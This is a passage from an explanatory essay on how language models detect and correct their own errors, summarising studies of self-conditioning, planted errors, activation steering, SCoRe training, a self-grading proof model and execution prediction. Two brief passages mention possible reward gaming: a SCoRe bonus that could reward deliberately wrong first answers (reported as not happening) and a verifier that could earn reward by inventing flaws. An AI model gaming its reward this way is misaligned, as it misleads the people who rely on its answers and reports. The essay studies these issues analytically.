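| b | Long-run error rate, % | Error rate after a half-wrong history, % |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 27 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 47 |

Positive feedback doesn't always make errors keep growing. In every row, the error rate eventually returns to its long-run value, but a larger b raises that value and slows the return. Negative feedback would require b to be below zero, so that a history full of mistakes made the model more accurate. In the experiment, such a history made models less accurate. The real relationship need not be a straight line, but its direction is clear. When Sinha and colleagues refer to the "negative feedback loop of self-conditioning", they use "negative" to mean harmful, although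 the loop is positive feedback in control terms.

Telling the models to check themselves did not reliably break the loop. On each turn, they were told to verify their last total, and to recalculate the whole sum if necessary, before adding the next number. The Gemma 3 models did better at first, but the checks filled their context windows sooner and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 models, this time with reasoning turned on, gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the checks.

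Removing old text worked better. Gemma 3 12B kept going for longer when the context held only the most recent turns, and shorter windows helped more. The remedy suits this task because the model needs only the last total and the next word, whereas an agent might need a fact from 50 turns earlier. A short window keeps old mistakes from making new ones more likely, but it can't correct a total that is already wrong. Some of the benefit may also come simply from the context being shorter.

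With thinking turned on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of entirely wrong answers as after an error-free one. Sinha and colleagues noticed that the reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers, and suggest that this may be why. If so, thinking brought b close to zero rather than below it. The models would then be avoiding positive feedback by ignoring their past errors, without correcting them.

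The lookup task is artificial, and evidence from ordinary agent runs is less precise. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20 and 48 percent resembled self-conditioning, for example because the agent kept repeating an earlier mistake. They caution that judging which steps in such runs are correct is often subjective.

Newer models are affected too. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) placed a wrong solution in the context, either as the model's earlier reply or as a suggestion from the user, and then asked for a solution. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro performed 38 percent worse on spatial maths problems and 40 percent worse on coding problems than without it. Models often repeated the wrong answer, much as weaker models returned the same draft under exact error reports. Small models' performance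 fell by at least another 14 percent when the context contained the mistake five times instead of once. Gemini 2.5 Pro could think, though with a limited budget, so thinking may protect a model less on these tasks than on running totals.

Correct text in the context also helps, but apparently less than errors hurt. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) edited models' long answers partway through and found that adding errors lowered later accuracy more than removing errors raised it.

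### A counter that stays ten too high

A planted error can also persist without growing. In Serval (2026), *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Qwen3 8B processed a ledger one record at a time, with thinking mode off, and included a running count of the records in each reply. In 20 undisturbed runs of 400 records each, the count was right all 8,000 times.

That record alone doesn't show good control, because the forecast heater's record also looked good until someone opened a window. Serval then ran a disturbance test in which the software changed the counter in the model's own reply, at about the hundredth record, to 10 more than the true value and let the run continue. The history might then read 99, 100, 111, and the model could still see every record. In all 20 runs, the counter was still exactly 10 too high 16 to 20 records later.

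The model was evidently adding 1 to the last number it had written. In Powers's terms this is a gain of +1, because an error of 10 is still an error of 10 after a pass through the loop. Like the forecast heater, the model did not compare its number with anything else.

In a second set of runs, the software put a line with the last correct count before each new record. The counter returned to the true value within two records in all 20 runs. The model could therefore use a correct count when the software supplied one, although the context already contained what it needed to work out the count itself.

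Serval inserted irrelevant text before every record, which made the counter go wrong in 15 of 20 runs. The counter never went wrong when an exact reminder followed the irrelevant text each time, but it went wrong in 19 runs when neutral text of the same length replaced the reminder. A single reminder after the first error was often not enough. The counter stayed wrong in 5 of 15 runs, and in 4 others it recovered but later failed again.

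These results come from one small model on a very simple counter. The model was also instructed to carry the previous value forward, which may partly explain the results.

### The same error in two places

A model that leaves an error in its text may be unable to detect it, or may detect it but fail to correct it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these possibilities by putting the same error in two places. In the paper's example, the user asks for 1 + 1. In one condition, the software starts the model's reply with the statement that the answer is 3, and the model ends its turn without objecting. In the other, the wrong answer is in the user's message, and the model explains that the answer is 2.

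For each model, Tsui calculated

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error)/(accuracy after the user's error)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when an error is its own rather than the user's. A model that reaches the right answer 80 percent of the time when the error is the user's, but 20 percent when the error is its own, has a blind spot of 75 percent. The average across 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5 percent, on errors ranging from off-by-one answers on trivial questions to faulty steps in competition maths. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, had a blind spot of 41.4 percent.

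These models therefore had a working comparator, but it often did nothing when the error was in their own turn. When the software added the word "Wait" after the planted error, the average blind spot shrank by 89.3 percent. The table shows how often models reached the right answer after an error in their own turn, averaged over the three sets of questions.

| Model | No addition, % | With "Wait", % | Reasoning version, % |
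|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (reasoning version: R1) | 56.7 | 90.2 | 90.8 |
| phi-4 | 32.5 | 70.1 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 11.7 | 86.8 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 4.5 | 79.3 | 89.4 |

"Wait" contains no information about the sum, but in this experiment it was in effect a correct error signal, because every item in the benchmark contained an error. The results show how often models correct wrong answers, but not how often the same word would make them abandon right ones. Predicting whether accuracy would rise under the two-state model requires both rates. When a reasoning model generates "Wait" without being prompted to, it also has to determine when to stop and check, so it carries out more of the loop itself.

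Tsui attributes the blind spot mainly to training data. A typical example from the ordinary training sets contained no words such as "Wait" or "Hmm". In two large sets of text written by reasoning models, the median example contained 30 and 170 of them, respectively. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two sets cut its blind spot by 76 percent. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some corrected their own errors slightly more often than the user's.

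The two conditions also differ in the models' activations, the lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text. Tsui calculated the average difference between the activations for an error in the model's turn and for the same error in the user's turn, then subtracted it from the activations while the model processed its own error. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B then corrected more of their errors. "Wait" barely changed the activations in this direction, so it seems to trigger correction in another way.

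Tests with planted errors overstate how well models catch their own mistakes. When Tsui took errors that models had made and put them in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them. The models may lack the information needed to catch the rest, or may accept them as readily in a user's message as in their own answers. Prompting the models to check again would probably help little with these errors.

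Training on planted errors may not solve this problem either. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, inserted artificial errors into chains of reasoning and trained models to recognise and correct them. The models did not improve significantly, even on simple tasks, largely because their own errors differed from the artificial ones. Even when they detected one of their own mistakes, they often repeated it. Tsui's training worked better, but it used a different kind of data and was tested on planted errors.

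### Errors planted in half-finished solutions

*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested models on maths problems after altering their partial solutions. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, and a second model then changed one detail, such as a number or an operator. The first model continued from the altered text as if it were all its own output, without being told of the change. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

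| Model | GSM8K, undisturbed | GSM8K, planted error | MATH-500, undisturbed | MATH-500, planted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 91.9 | 90.0 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 85.5 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 75.0 | 52.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 85.1 | 54.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 57.8 | 25.4 |
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 59.0 | 18.0 |

R1, a reasoning model, recovered almost completely. The two ordinary models with about 70 billion parameters solved roughly half as many GSM8K problems as before, and the smallest models mostly failed.

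Silver and colleagues present these results as evidence that models correct themselves more than people think, while Tsui emphasises how often they don't, but the measurements are compatible. Llama 3.3 70B is in both experiments. On Tsui's altered GSM8K solutions, it had a blind spot of about 69 percent, meaning it repaired its own errors about a third as often as the user's. In Silver's experiment, it solved 43 percent of the GSM8K problems after an error. In both cases, the model sometimes corrected itself, but much less often than it could. Silver's solutions also break off partway, so the model has to keep working, whereas in Tsui's simplest questions the wrong answer is already complete and the model can stop.

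In one transcript, the problem gives Eliza's overtime rate as 1.2 times her normal rate, but the altered solution used 1.5 and calculated $15 an hour. Llama 3.3 70B's continuation pointed out the 1.2 in the problem and recalculated the rate as $12. The model detected the gap between the reference (the problem) and the measurement (the half-written solution) with no outside signal after the prompt. In another transcript, Lloyd earns $10 an hour, but the altered solution used $12. Qwen 2.5 72B continued with $12 and got the wrong answer.

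Silver and colleagues acknowledge that their planted errors, many of which contradicted a number in the prompt, may make recovery artificially easy. Style also mattered for QwQ, which solved 66 percent of the GSM8K problems when the altered opening was its own but 24 percent when another model had written it. For R1, who wrote the opening made almost no difference.

A right final answer does not prove that the model corrected a planted error. In one transcript, the altered text says that a carton of ice cream holds 20 servings, but a small model divides by 15, the number in the problem, without mentioning the discrepancy. The model may have detected the error, or it may have taken the number from the problem without using the altered line. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) sorted continuations after a planted error into three groups. The model explicitly corrected the error in 27 percent,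 reached the right answer without mentioning the error in 45 percent, and carried the error through to a wrong answer in 28 percent. The shares depend on the sorting method, and a set of fixed rules found explicit corrections in only 18 percent. With either method, counting right answers overstates how often the model explicitly corrects the error.

Thinking models seem to recover from failures more often than ordinary models on only some tasks. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) examined reasoning that contained at least one detectable failure. Thinking models recovered two to three times as often as ordinary ones on tasks that reward step-by-step computation, but less often on LogiQA2, a set of logic questions.

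### Pushing a model off topic from the inside

All of these experiments changed the text before the model wrote its next word. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, instead disturbed the model itself throughout its writing. They used activation steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations at one layer for every token the model writes. The right list makes the model keep writing about a particular subject. They found such lists with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts.

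The prompts were 38 everyday requests, such as how to organise a closet or change a bike tyre, and the steering features were unrelated to them. McKenzie and colleagues adjusted the strength of each intervention so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average. Weaker interventions had little effect, and stronger ones produced gibberish. Another model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, scored the answers and divided them into attempts wherever the steered model explicitly started again.

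McKenzie and colleagues published a transcript in which Llama 3.3 70B is asked how to calculate probability while its activations are steered with a feature for body positions. It answers that the method depends on how you stand, and tells the reader to lean forward with closed eyes and count the "zaps" they feel. After a passage about sitting, it writes "Wait, I made a mistake!", says that these methods are not real, and begins an ordinary explanation of probability. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75. The steering was still on during the second attempt, which included a stray reference to Snell's law of refraction.

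Such recoveries were rare. Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4 percent of 4,877 steered answers, and in about half of those the last attempt was better than the first, which gives a recovery rate of 3.8 percent. Four smaller models recovered less than 1 percent of the time. None of the models restarted in 7,892 trials without steering, so steering caused the restarts.

The count includes only recoveries that the model announces. McKenzie and colleagues also tried to count silent ones, but they did not use those figures because the judging model marked recoveries where a human rater found little or no recovery.

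To look for a cause inside the model, the researchers identified 26 features whose activity differed between answers that matched their question and answers paired with the wrong question. Setting all 26 to zero reduced the restart rate from 7.4 to 5.5 percent and the recovery rate from 3.8 to 2.8 percent. Silencing random features that were about as active did not reduce either rate. The 26 features therefore contribute to restarts, but most restarts still occurred without them. They are also not a clean detector of off-topic text, since about half of them were equally active or less active on such text.

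The search for these features used the same 38 prompts as the test, so McKenzie and colleagues repeated the experiment on 20 new prompts. Silencing all 26 features lowered the recovery rate from 5.0 to 3.8 percent. With about 240 answers in each condition, that is a difference of about three answers, which is too small to add much support.

### Reading the text and resisting the push

A model that restarts its answer might be detecting a problem in its activations, or it might be responding only to the text it has written. McKenzie and colleagues tested this by taking off-topic answers produced while the model's activations were being altered (steered), copying the first 500 to 2,000 characters into the start of a new answer, and letting the model continue without steering. The model restarted in 7.0 to 13.5 percent of these cases, compared with 2 to 3 percent of steered runs on the same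 prompts. About 95 percent of the restarts without steering improved the answer, compared with about 50 percent under steering. The off-topic text was therefore enough to trigger a restart, and steering made restarts rarer and less successful.

The model's behavior after a restart is harder to explain, because once it has written a few sentences about probability, those sentences may keep it on the subject. In a second control, McKenzie and colleagues took 447 recoveries and compared how relevant the steered text that followed was under three conditions.

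| What the steered text followed | Average relevance score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.7 |
| On-topic text written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own correction | 54.5 |

On-topic text raised the score by 21.8 points and the model's own correction raised it by 45.8, so having relevant text in the context accounts for about half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest several explanations for the rest. A correction that rejects the earlier topic may guide the model more strongly than text that is merely on topic, or writing the correction may engage some internal mechanism.

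Some of the apparent resistance may also have a simpler explanation. The paper defines a recovery as an answer that improved after a restart, so the third condition seems to consist of cases that had already succeeded, while the continuations in the second condition could succeed or fail. That difference alone would widen the gap.

### How much of this is negative feedback?

In the steering experiment, the reference was the user's question, which came from outside the model and stayed in its context. The measured variable was the topic of the answer, which the model could read in its own text. The model compared the two itself. When the topic drifted, the model sometimes wrote something it would not otherwise have written, and the drift shrank. This fits the definition of negative feedback, although the model received no outside signal after the prompt.

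The finding that restarts depend on the text weakens the idea that the model monitors its own activations. But the negative-feedback reading doesn't require such monitoring, because the control without steering shows that the model can respond to the written answer alone.

The feedback is still weak. More than 96 percent of the steered answers showed no explicit recovery, and even the successful corrections could contain traces of the unwanted subject. Steering is a somewhat harder test than an external disturbance, though, because it also disturbs the part of the system that has to notice the problem.

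R1's recoveries from altered solutions are much more reliable, and some transcripts from other models explicitly show the comparison with the prompt. But those errors occurred once, before the model continued, and a model could sometimes avoid them just by not using the altered line. In the steering experiment, the disturbance also acts on every word of the correction.

The strength of this feedback also depends on the prompt. When McKenzie and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, its restart rate rose from 7.4 to 31.7 percent and its recovery rate from 3.8 to 14.8 percent. About half of the restarts still failed to improve the answer. Training Llama 3.1 8B on artificial examples of self-correction also increased the number of restarts, but not the share that succeeded.

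## Predicting the outside signal instead of receiving it

In the experiments above, models recovered by comparing their text with the prompt, but that comparison cannot show what a program will print on a particular machine. A model with no outside signal can still predict the signal and compare the prediction with its goal, as the forecast heater did. Animals make such predictions whenever they move, and developers now train some language models to make them too.

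### The copy of a motor command

When the scene shifts across a fly's eyes, a reflex turns the fly to follow it. The scene also shifts when the fly turns on its own, yet the reflex does not undo the turn. *A History of Corollary Discharge* describes the explanation that von Holst and Mittelstaedt proposed in 1950: the nervous system keeps a copy of the motor command (an efference copy) and uses it to subtract the sensation that the movement should cause, so only the remainder triggers the reflex.

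Suppose a fly turns 10 degrees to the right. The scene shifts 10 degrees to the left, as expected, so subtracting the prediction leaves zero. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt rotated a fly's head by 180 degrees about its long axis, which reversed the shift. The same turn now moves the scene 10 degrees to the right. The fly still subtracts the expected 10 degrees to the left, but this prediction has the wrong sign, so the remainder is 20 degrees to the right. The reflex then turns the fly further right, which produces another remainder, so a reflex that normally stabilises the fly becomes positive feedback. Flies treated this way circled continuously in whichever direction they had started, which they would not have done if they simply switched the reflex off while moving.

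To be useful in this way, a command has to be converted into its expected result by a forward model. For an arm, the forward model predicts where the arm is now from its last known position and the latest commands. The brain needs this prediction because sensory signals arrive late. Visual signals take about 30 milliseconds to reach the primary visual cortex and about 80 to reach the parietal cortex, according to *The Cerebro-Cerebellum as a Locus of Forward Model*. *A Review of Sensory Feedback in Upper-Limb Prostheses* puts the whole delay, including processing, at 50 to 300 milliseconds.

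*Dysmetria and Errors in Predictions* explains why a late measurement makes a hand overshoot. Suppose a hand is 20 cm from a cup and the brain closes half of the reported gap every 50 milliseconds. With immediate reports, the gap shrinks to 10, 5 and then 2.5 cm. If the reports are 100 milliseconds late, the first three corrections all respond to the original 20 cm, so each moves the hand 10 cm, leaving it 10 cm past the cup. The next correction pushes it 5 cm further. A forward model prevents this by subtracting the commanded movements that the late report doesn't yet include. After the first correction, it gives a gap of 10 cm, so the next movement is 5 cm, as it would be without the delay.

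Because of these delays, some researchers proposed that a fast reach follows a preset program until the very end. Desmurget and Grafton, in *Forward modeling allows feedback control for fast reaching movements*, argue that a forward model lets the brain correct the reach while it is under way. In healthy people, the brain combines the model's prediction with sensory feedback, and Sabes, in *The planning and control of reaching movements*, cites evidence that it does so in a statistically optimal way.

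### Reaching without limb sensation

A few people have lost the sense of where their limbs are, usually through nerve damage, but their muscles still work. They keep a surprising ability to make well-practised movements but have marked deficits in feedback control, according to *Understanding implicit sensorimotor adaptation as a process of proprioceptive re-alignment*.

One such patient, GO, could tap his fingers, wave and trace shapes with his hand while watching it, but not after about 30 seconds without sight or touch (*The contributions of vision and haptics to reaching and grasping*). Another, GL, reached as accurately as other people when she could see, but made larger errors when she could not (*Does Proprioception Influence Human Spatial Cognition?*). Such patients have to watch an arm even to hold it still (*Mapping Proprioception across a 2D Horizontal Workspace*). A likely reason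 is that each command moves the arm slightly more or less than predicted, and without a measurement these differences add up, much as the room's temperature drifted from its forecast.

Coslett, Buxbaum and Schwoebel (2008), in *Accurate Reaching after Active But Not Passive Movements of the Hand*, in effect ran a disturbance test on a patient called JD. Without seeing her hand, JD reached accurately for a target after moving the hand to a landmark herself, but her reach was severely impaired when the hand had been moved there for her. The hand was in the same place both times, but JD had issued no command for the passive movement, so there was no copy of a command from which to predict the hand's new position.

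Patients without limb sensation can still adjust to a change they can see. Sabes reports that when the target moved during a reach and their hand was out of sight, they were as accurate as other people. They could see the target's new position and had to predict only the position of their hand.

### Rewarding a corrected second answer

Language models get their predictions from training. One approach is to train a model on whether its revisions improve its answers, and then remove the answer key. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues did this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on maths problems in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), using a method called SCoRe. During training, software compared the model's first and second answers with the key. During testing, the model was told only that its solution might contain an error, whether or not it did.

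Before training, this prompt lowered the model's score from 52.6 to 41.4 percent, like much of the untrained self-review described earlier. The obvious remedy is to fine-tune the model to imitate examples of good corrections. The table compares three versions of this approach with SCoRe, with all results given as percentages of the 500 test problems.

| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
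|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Imitating its own successful revisions | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| Imitating pairs of wrong and right answers | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| The same, plus pairs of right answers | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

In the first version, every example began with a wrong answer, so the model had no examples of leaving a correct answer unchanged. Adding such examples to the paired answers made the model's revisions so conservative that none changed whether an answer was correct.

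Fine-tuning also taught models to correct the errors they made before training, which differed from the ones they made afterward. In a similar experiment on code, a model trained on pairs repaired another model's faulty programs almost as well as SCoRe did (59.8 percent against 60.6), but revising its own programs lowered its score from 56.1 to 54.3 percent.

Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch by having the model write its own answers during training and rewarding the good ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning still failed to teach self-correction, because the model could earn the same reward by correcting its first answer or by giving its best answer first and repeating it. The model learned to repeat its answer, so both answers improved, but the second improved on the first by no more than before.

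SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. In the first, the model earns a reward for right second answers, while a penalty keeps its first answers close to what it would have written before training. It can then earn more only by changing what it does on the second attempt. In the second stage, both answers count, and the second also earns a bonus for progress. With a reward r of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the second answer earns

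r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

where α is a positive number, ideally above 1. If α is 2, turning a wrong answer into a right one earns 3, repeating a right answer earns 1, and spoiling a right answer costs 2. In principle, this makes it profitable to get the first answer wrong on purpose, since the two answers together then earn 3 instead of 2. That does not seem to have happened, because first answers were right 60.0 percent of the time with or without the bonus. The gain from revision fell from 4.4 points to 2.2 without the first stage and to 2.6 without the bonus.

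Revision raised the trained model's score by 4.4 points, whereas before training it had lowered the score by 11.2. Of this 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers, although the trained model also had fewer wrong answers to correct. On code, most of the improvement came from correcting wrong answers. After training, revision raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's HumanEval score from 52.4 to 64.6 percent, compared with a rise from 53.7 to 56.7 percent before training.

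On maths, SCoRe corrected 14.5 percent of its wrong answers and broke 2.3 percent of its right ones. In the two-state model, accuracy would settle at about 86 percent if those rates continued, compared with 24 percent at the untrained model's rates. Kumar and colleagues trained for only one revision, so later ones may work less well. But 86 percent is far above the 60 percent accuracy of the first answers, which is a sign of real correction. Revision also improved accuracy more than extra sampling did. With 32 solutions per problem, majority voting gained 7.4 points when all the solutions were fresh answers and 10.5 points when half were revisions.

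### A prover that grades itself

A maths proof has no single final answer to compare with a key, and a right conclusion can follow from faulty reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a model, the verifier, to predict the grade an expert would give. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier then wrote an analysis of each proof and gave it a score, and received a higher reward the closer that score was to the expert's.

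Under this reward, the verifier could still earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and reporting a flaw that did not exist. The experts therefore also graded the verifier's analyses, and another model trained on those grades checked whether each reported flaw was real. With this check added to the reward, the average quality of the analyses, as measured by the checking model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before.

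The verifier then helped train a prover, which at first tended to grade its own proofs as correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Next, the prover had to write a proof and grade it. The proof's score made up 76 percent of the reward, and the accuracy and quality of the self-grade made up 24 percent. A worthless proof graded as worthless could earn 0.24, whereas the same proof graded as perfect earned nothing. The prover's best strategy was to find and fix the flaws before finishing.

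Human grading became less frequent as training went on, and an automatic procedure replaced it in the last two rounds. The verifier analysed each new proof many times, and further checks tested the flaws it reported. A proof received the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses supported, or a 1 if no analysis found a real flaw. In spot checks, these labels agreed well with expert judgement. The procedure can still pass on errors that the analyses share, because a flawed proof receives a 1 if every analysis misses the flaw.

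For the hardest problems, the finished prover wrote 64 proofs, graded each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. It received no outside signal about any of them. Experts then judged that it had fully solved 5 of the 6 problems in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of 12 in the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 of the model's own checks, and for the others the model had usually identified the real flaws. Its grades therefore predicted the experts' grades well, at least on these contests. Proofs are also well suited to self-grading, since everything that determines their validity is on the page.

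### Predicting what code will do

In *CWM*, Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025) trained Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model, to predict the result of running a program, which the code only partly shows. The researchers ran more than 120 million Python functions and recorded the local variables before and after each line. The model learned to write the same record from the code alone. For example, given a function that sets y to x + 1 and a call with x = 3, it should write that y is now 4. One stated aim was reasoning about execution without access to a live environment.

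These predictions are good on short programs, but they fail more often on text. *Debugging code world models* (Rahmani, 2026) found that Code World Model correctly predicted the output of 85 percent of the short functions in a standard test. Text values made up 46 percent of the outputs but 73 percent of the wrong predictions. When Rahmani nested five simple operations inside one another, the model was always right for non-text values, such as numbers and lists, but right only 25 percent of the time for text. This is probably because models receive text in fragments, and the same characters can be split differently depending on what surrounds them.

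Errors also built up over long runs. In another test, the program repeatedly shuffled the values of five variables, and the model had to write each command and the resulting values. Its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 commands, usually because it wrote the wrong next command, which made every later value wrong. When the software supplied the right command at each step, the model was still 90 percent accurate after 128 commands. Like GO's hand movements, the simulation stayed accurate much longer with regular corrections from outside.

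Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, built a debugging loop on such predictions. The model writes a program, predicts its output on each test in the problem description, and compares the predicted outputs with the expected ones. It then either submits the program or writes a new version, for up to ten versions. The model makes its predictions in a separate context that omits the expected output, because it might otherwise copy that output and make the comparison useless.

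The models that imagined traces in Self-Debugging had no special training for the task, but Code World Model was trained both to solve problems and to predict outputs. The table shows the percentage of competition problems solved, judged on hidden tests. The model in the first column was trained only to solve problems and had one attempt.

| Problems | No feedback | Predicted outputs | Real outputs |
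|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 60.8 | 63.2 | 65.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 61.0 | 62.3 | 63.8 |

Predicted outputs raised scores about half as much as real ones did. Some of both gains may come from the extra attempts and the different training. On CodeContests, the loop with predicted outputs fixed about 25 percent of the initially wrong programs and broke about 9 percent of the initially correct ones, which raised the score from 57.8 to 63.2 percent.

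Maimon and colleagues also ran the same loop with models that lacked this training, and the models' scores fell. The standard version of Code World Model lost 4.8 points on CodeContests and 7.4 on LiveCodeBench, while Qwen3 32B lost 10.6 and 20.1. These models often predicted outputs wrongly and ignored the feedback. The trained model received real outputs as feedback throughout its training, and predictions replaced them only at test time.

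Whole software projects are harder to simulate. *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave a coding agent real access to files but had another model predict the output whenever the agent asked to run code. The agent, built on MiniMax-M2.1, fixed 68.4 percent of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified with real execution, 60.2 percent with the best predictor, and 56.2 percent when MiniMax-M2.1 also served as the predictor.

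Even these figures overstate how well the predictors would do in ordinary work, because their prompts included the correct patch, which the agent never received and which nobody has in ordinary work. Sun and colleagues did not test the agent with no execution results at all, so the predictions may have been worse than giving it no results. In an earlier experiment, two commercial agents lost only about one point when they could not run code freely. An agent may act on a convincing false result when, without any result, it could have fallen back on reading the code.

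Predicted execution results worked about as well as real ones for training. Agents trained on 5,700 runs with predicted execution fixed 52.2 percent of bugs in a real environment, compared with 51.4 percent for agents trained on the same number of runs with real execution.

### Calibration in the past

On one view, the comparator in these systems is now inside the model and needs no outside signal. SCoRe improves its answers without a key, and the self-grading prover revises proofs that no one else has read. On the other view, the outside signal has only moved earlier, into training. Training used the answer key, the mathematicians' grades and the Python interpreter, and without them the model would have had nothing to imitate or earn rewards from. *A Review of Sensory Feedback in Upper-Limb Prostheses* describes both in human movement, where people learn internal models from feedback and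 can then use them in place of feedback.

The second view is right about where the ability came from, but that origin does not make the comparator an outside one. A factory calibrates a thermostat's sensor against a more accurate thermometer, but the thermostat itself compares the living room's temperature with 20 °C. Similarly, the answer key used to train SCoRe is not a comparator in a conversation a year later, because it is not used in that conversation. If past calibration counted as an outside comparator, every working comparator would be an outside one, and there would be no distinction between inside and outside comparators.

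The first view is wrong to treat a prediction as a substitute for any measurement. Even if the same factory had calibrated both the thermometer and the forecast heater's formula, only the thermometer would have responded to the open window. Calibration determines how a device converts its input into a reading, but it doesn't supply the input.

A library update that never reaches the context does not change the model's predictions about code, just as it did not change an agent's actions in the disturbance test. The predicted error can then be zero even when the real error is not.

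This failure does not arise for a proof, because a valid proof remains valid after the model's training ends. An accurate enough internal comparator is sufficient for goals of that kind. For goals that depend on the current state of something outside the text, past calibration is sufficient only while that state does not change.

### When the library changes

The cleanest test would give an execution predictor a program that uses a library released after its training, then compare how well it debugs the program with predicted runs and with real ones. None of the experiments on predicted execution described here included this test. Studies of changing libraries come close, but they test models that write code rather than models that simulate it.

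*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah et al., 2025) contains 328 Python problems, each requiring a specified version of a library. In one, the model has to draw a chart with version 0.13.0 of the plotting library Seaborn. GPT-4o mini set the smoothing width with the parameter `bw`, which that version had replaced with two others. The code looks correct to a reader who remembers the older version, but the test's error message named the old parameter and both replacements.

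The table shows the percentage of problems solved on hidden tests. In the last column, models revised failed programs after receiving the error from a visible test.

| Model | Direct answer | Reasoning step by step | After a real error message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8 | 45.1 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5 | 47.9 | 63.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 44.2 | 24.1 | 68.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 30.2 | 36.6 | 52.1 |

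Error messages raised the scores of all 17 models in the main comparison by 11 to 34 points. Extra reasoning without running the program helped some models and hurt others. The comparison slightly favours the error messages, since they came with a second attempt and only failed programs went back for revision. Some messages also contained the fix, as in the Seaborn example.

Most of these library versions were released before the models' training ended, so the training data probably included them. The difficulty was recalling the right version out of several. Versions released after training should be harder, and *LibEvoBench* (2026) suggests that they are. For most models, accuracy on functions that change between versions fell for newer versions, while accuracy on stable functions hardly changed. The faulty code passes static checks, which examine a program without running it, so even an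 outside tool may report no error until the program runs.

A self-check has the same limit. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) includes a prompt that tells the model to verify that a removed function does not appear in its code. The model can do that by rereading, but only if its training or the prompt identifies the removed function. The researchers ran the code with the exact library version to decide whether it was fully correct. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) prepares two environments for each task, one with the old versions and one with the new. It keeps only tasks where GPT-5.4's program, written without any added material, fails in at least one environment.

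A model whose prompt includes the documentation can sometimes correctly predict how a new version will behave. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* mentions earlier work in which retrieving the documentation for the right version improved code completion. But the documentation is then an outside signal, even though nobody ran the program. It is a weaker signal than a run because it can be out of date or omit the relevant function.

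People who have lost limb sensation can recalibrate similarly. In one experiment in *Proprioceptive loss and the perception, control and learning of arm movements*, three patients steered a cursor to a target while a robot arm pushed their hand sideways with an unfamiliar force. They could see the cursor, and they corrected for errors on one trial in the next. *Control of wrist movement in deafferented man* describes how the patient IW had taught himself to move again over several years by watching his limbs. A language model's weights do not normally change while it works, so an error message can correct its next attempt only while the message stays in its context.

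## One coding agent described at three boundaries

An error message from a test comes from outside the model but from inside the agent, because the software that ran the test is part of the agent. Whether a comparator counts as external therefore depends on which boundary is used.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent for a function that works out how many pages a list fills, given the number of items and the number per page. The model writes a function that divides the first number by the second and drops the remainder, then sends the harness a request to run the project's tests. One test, which the project's developers wrote, uses 10 items at 4 per page. It fails with a message that the result was 2 and should have been 3. The model changes the function to round up and requests another run, and the tests pass.

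### The same message inside and outside

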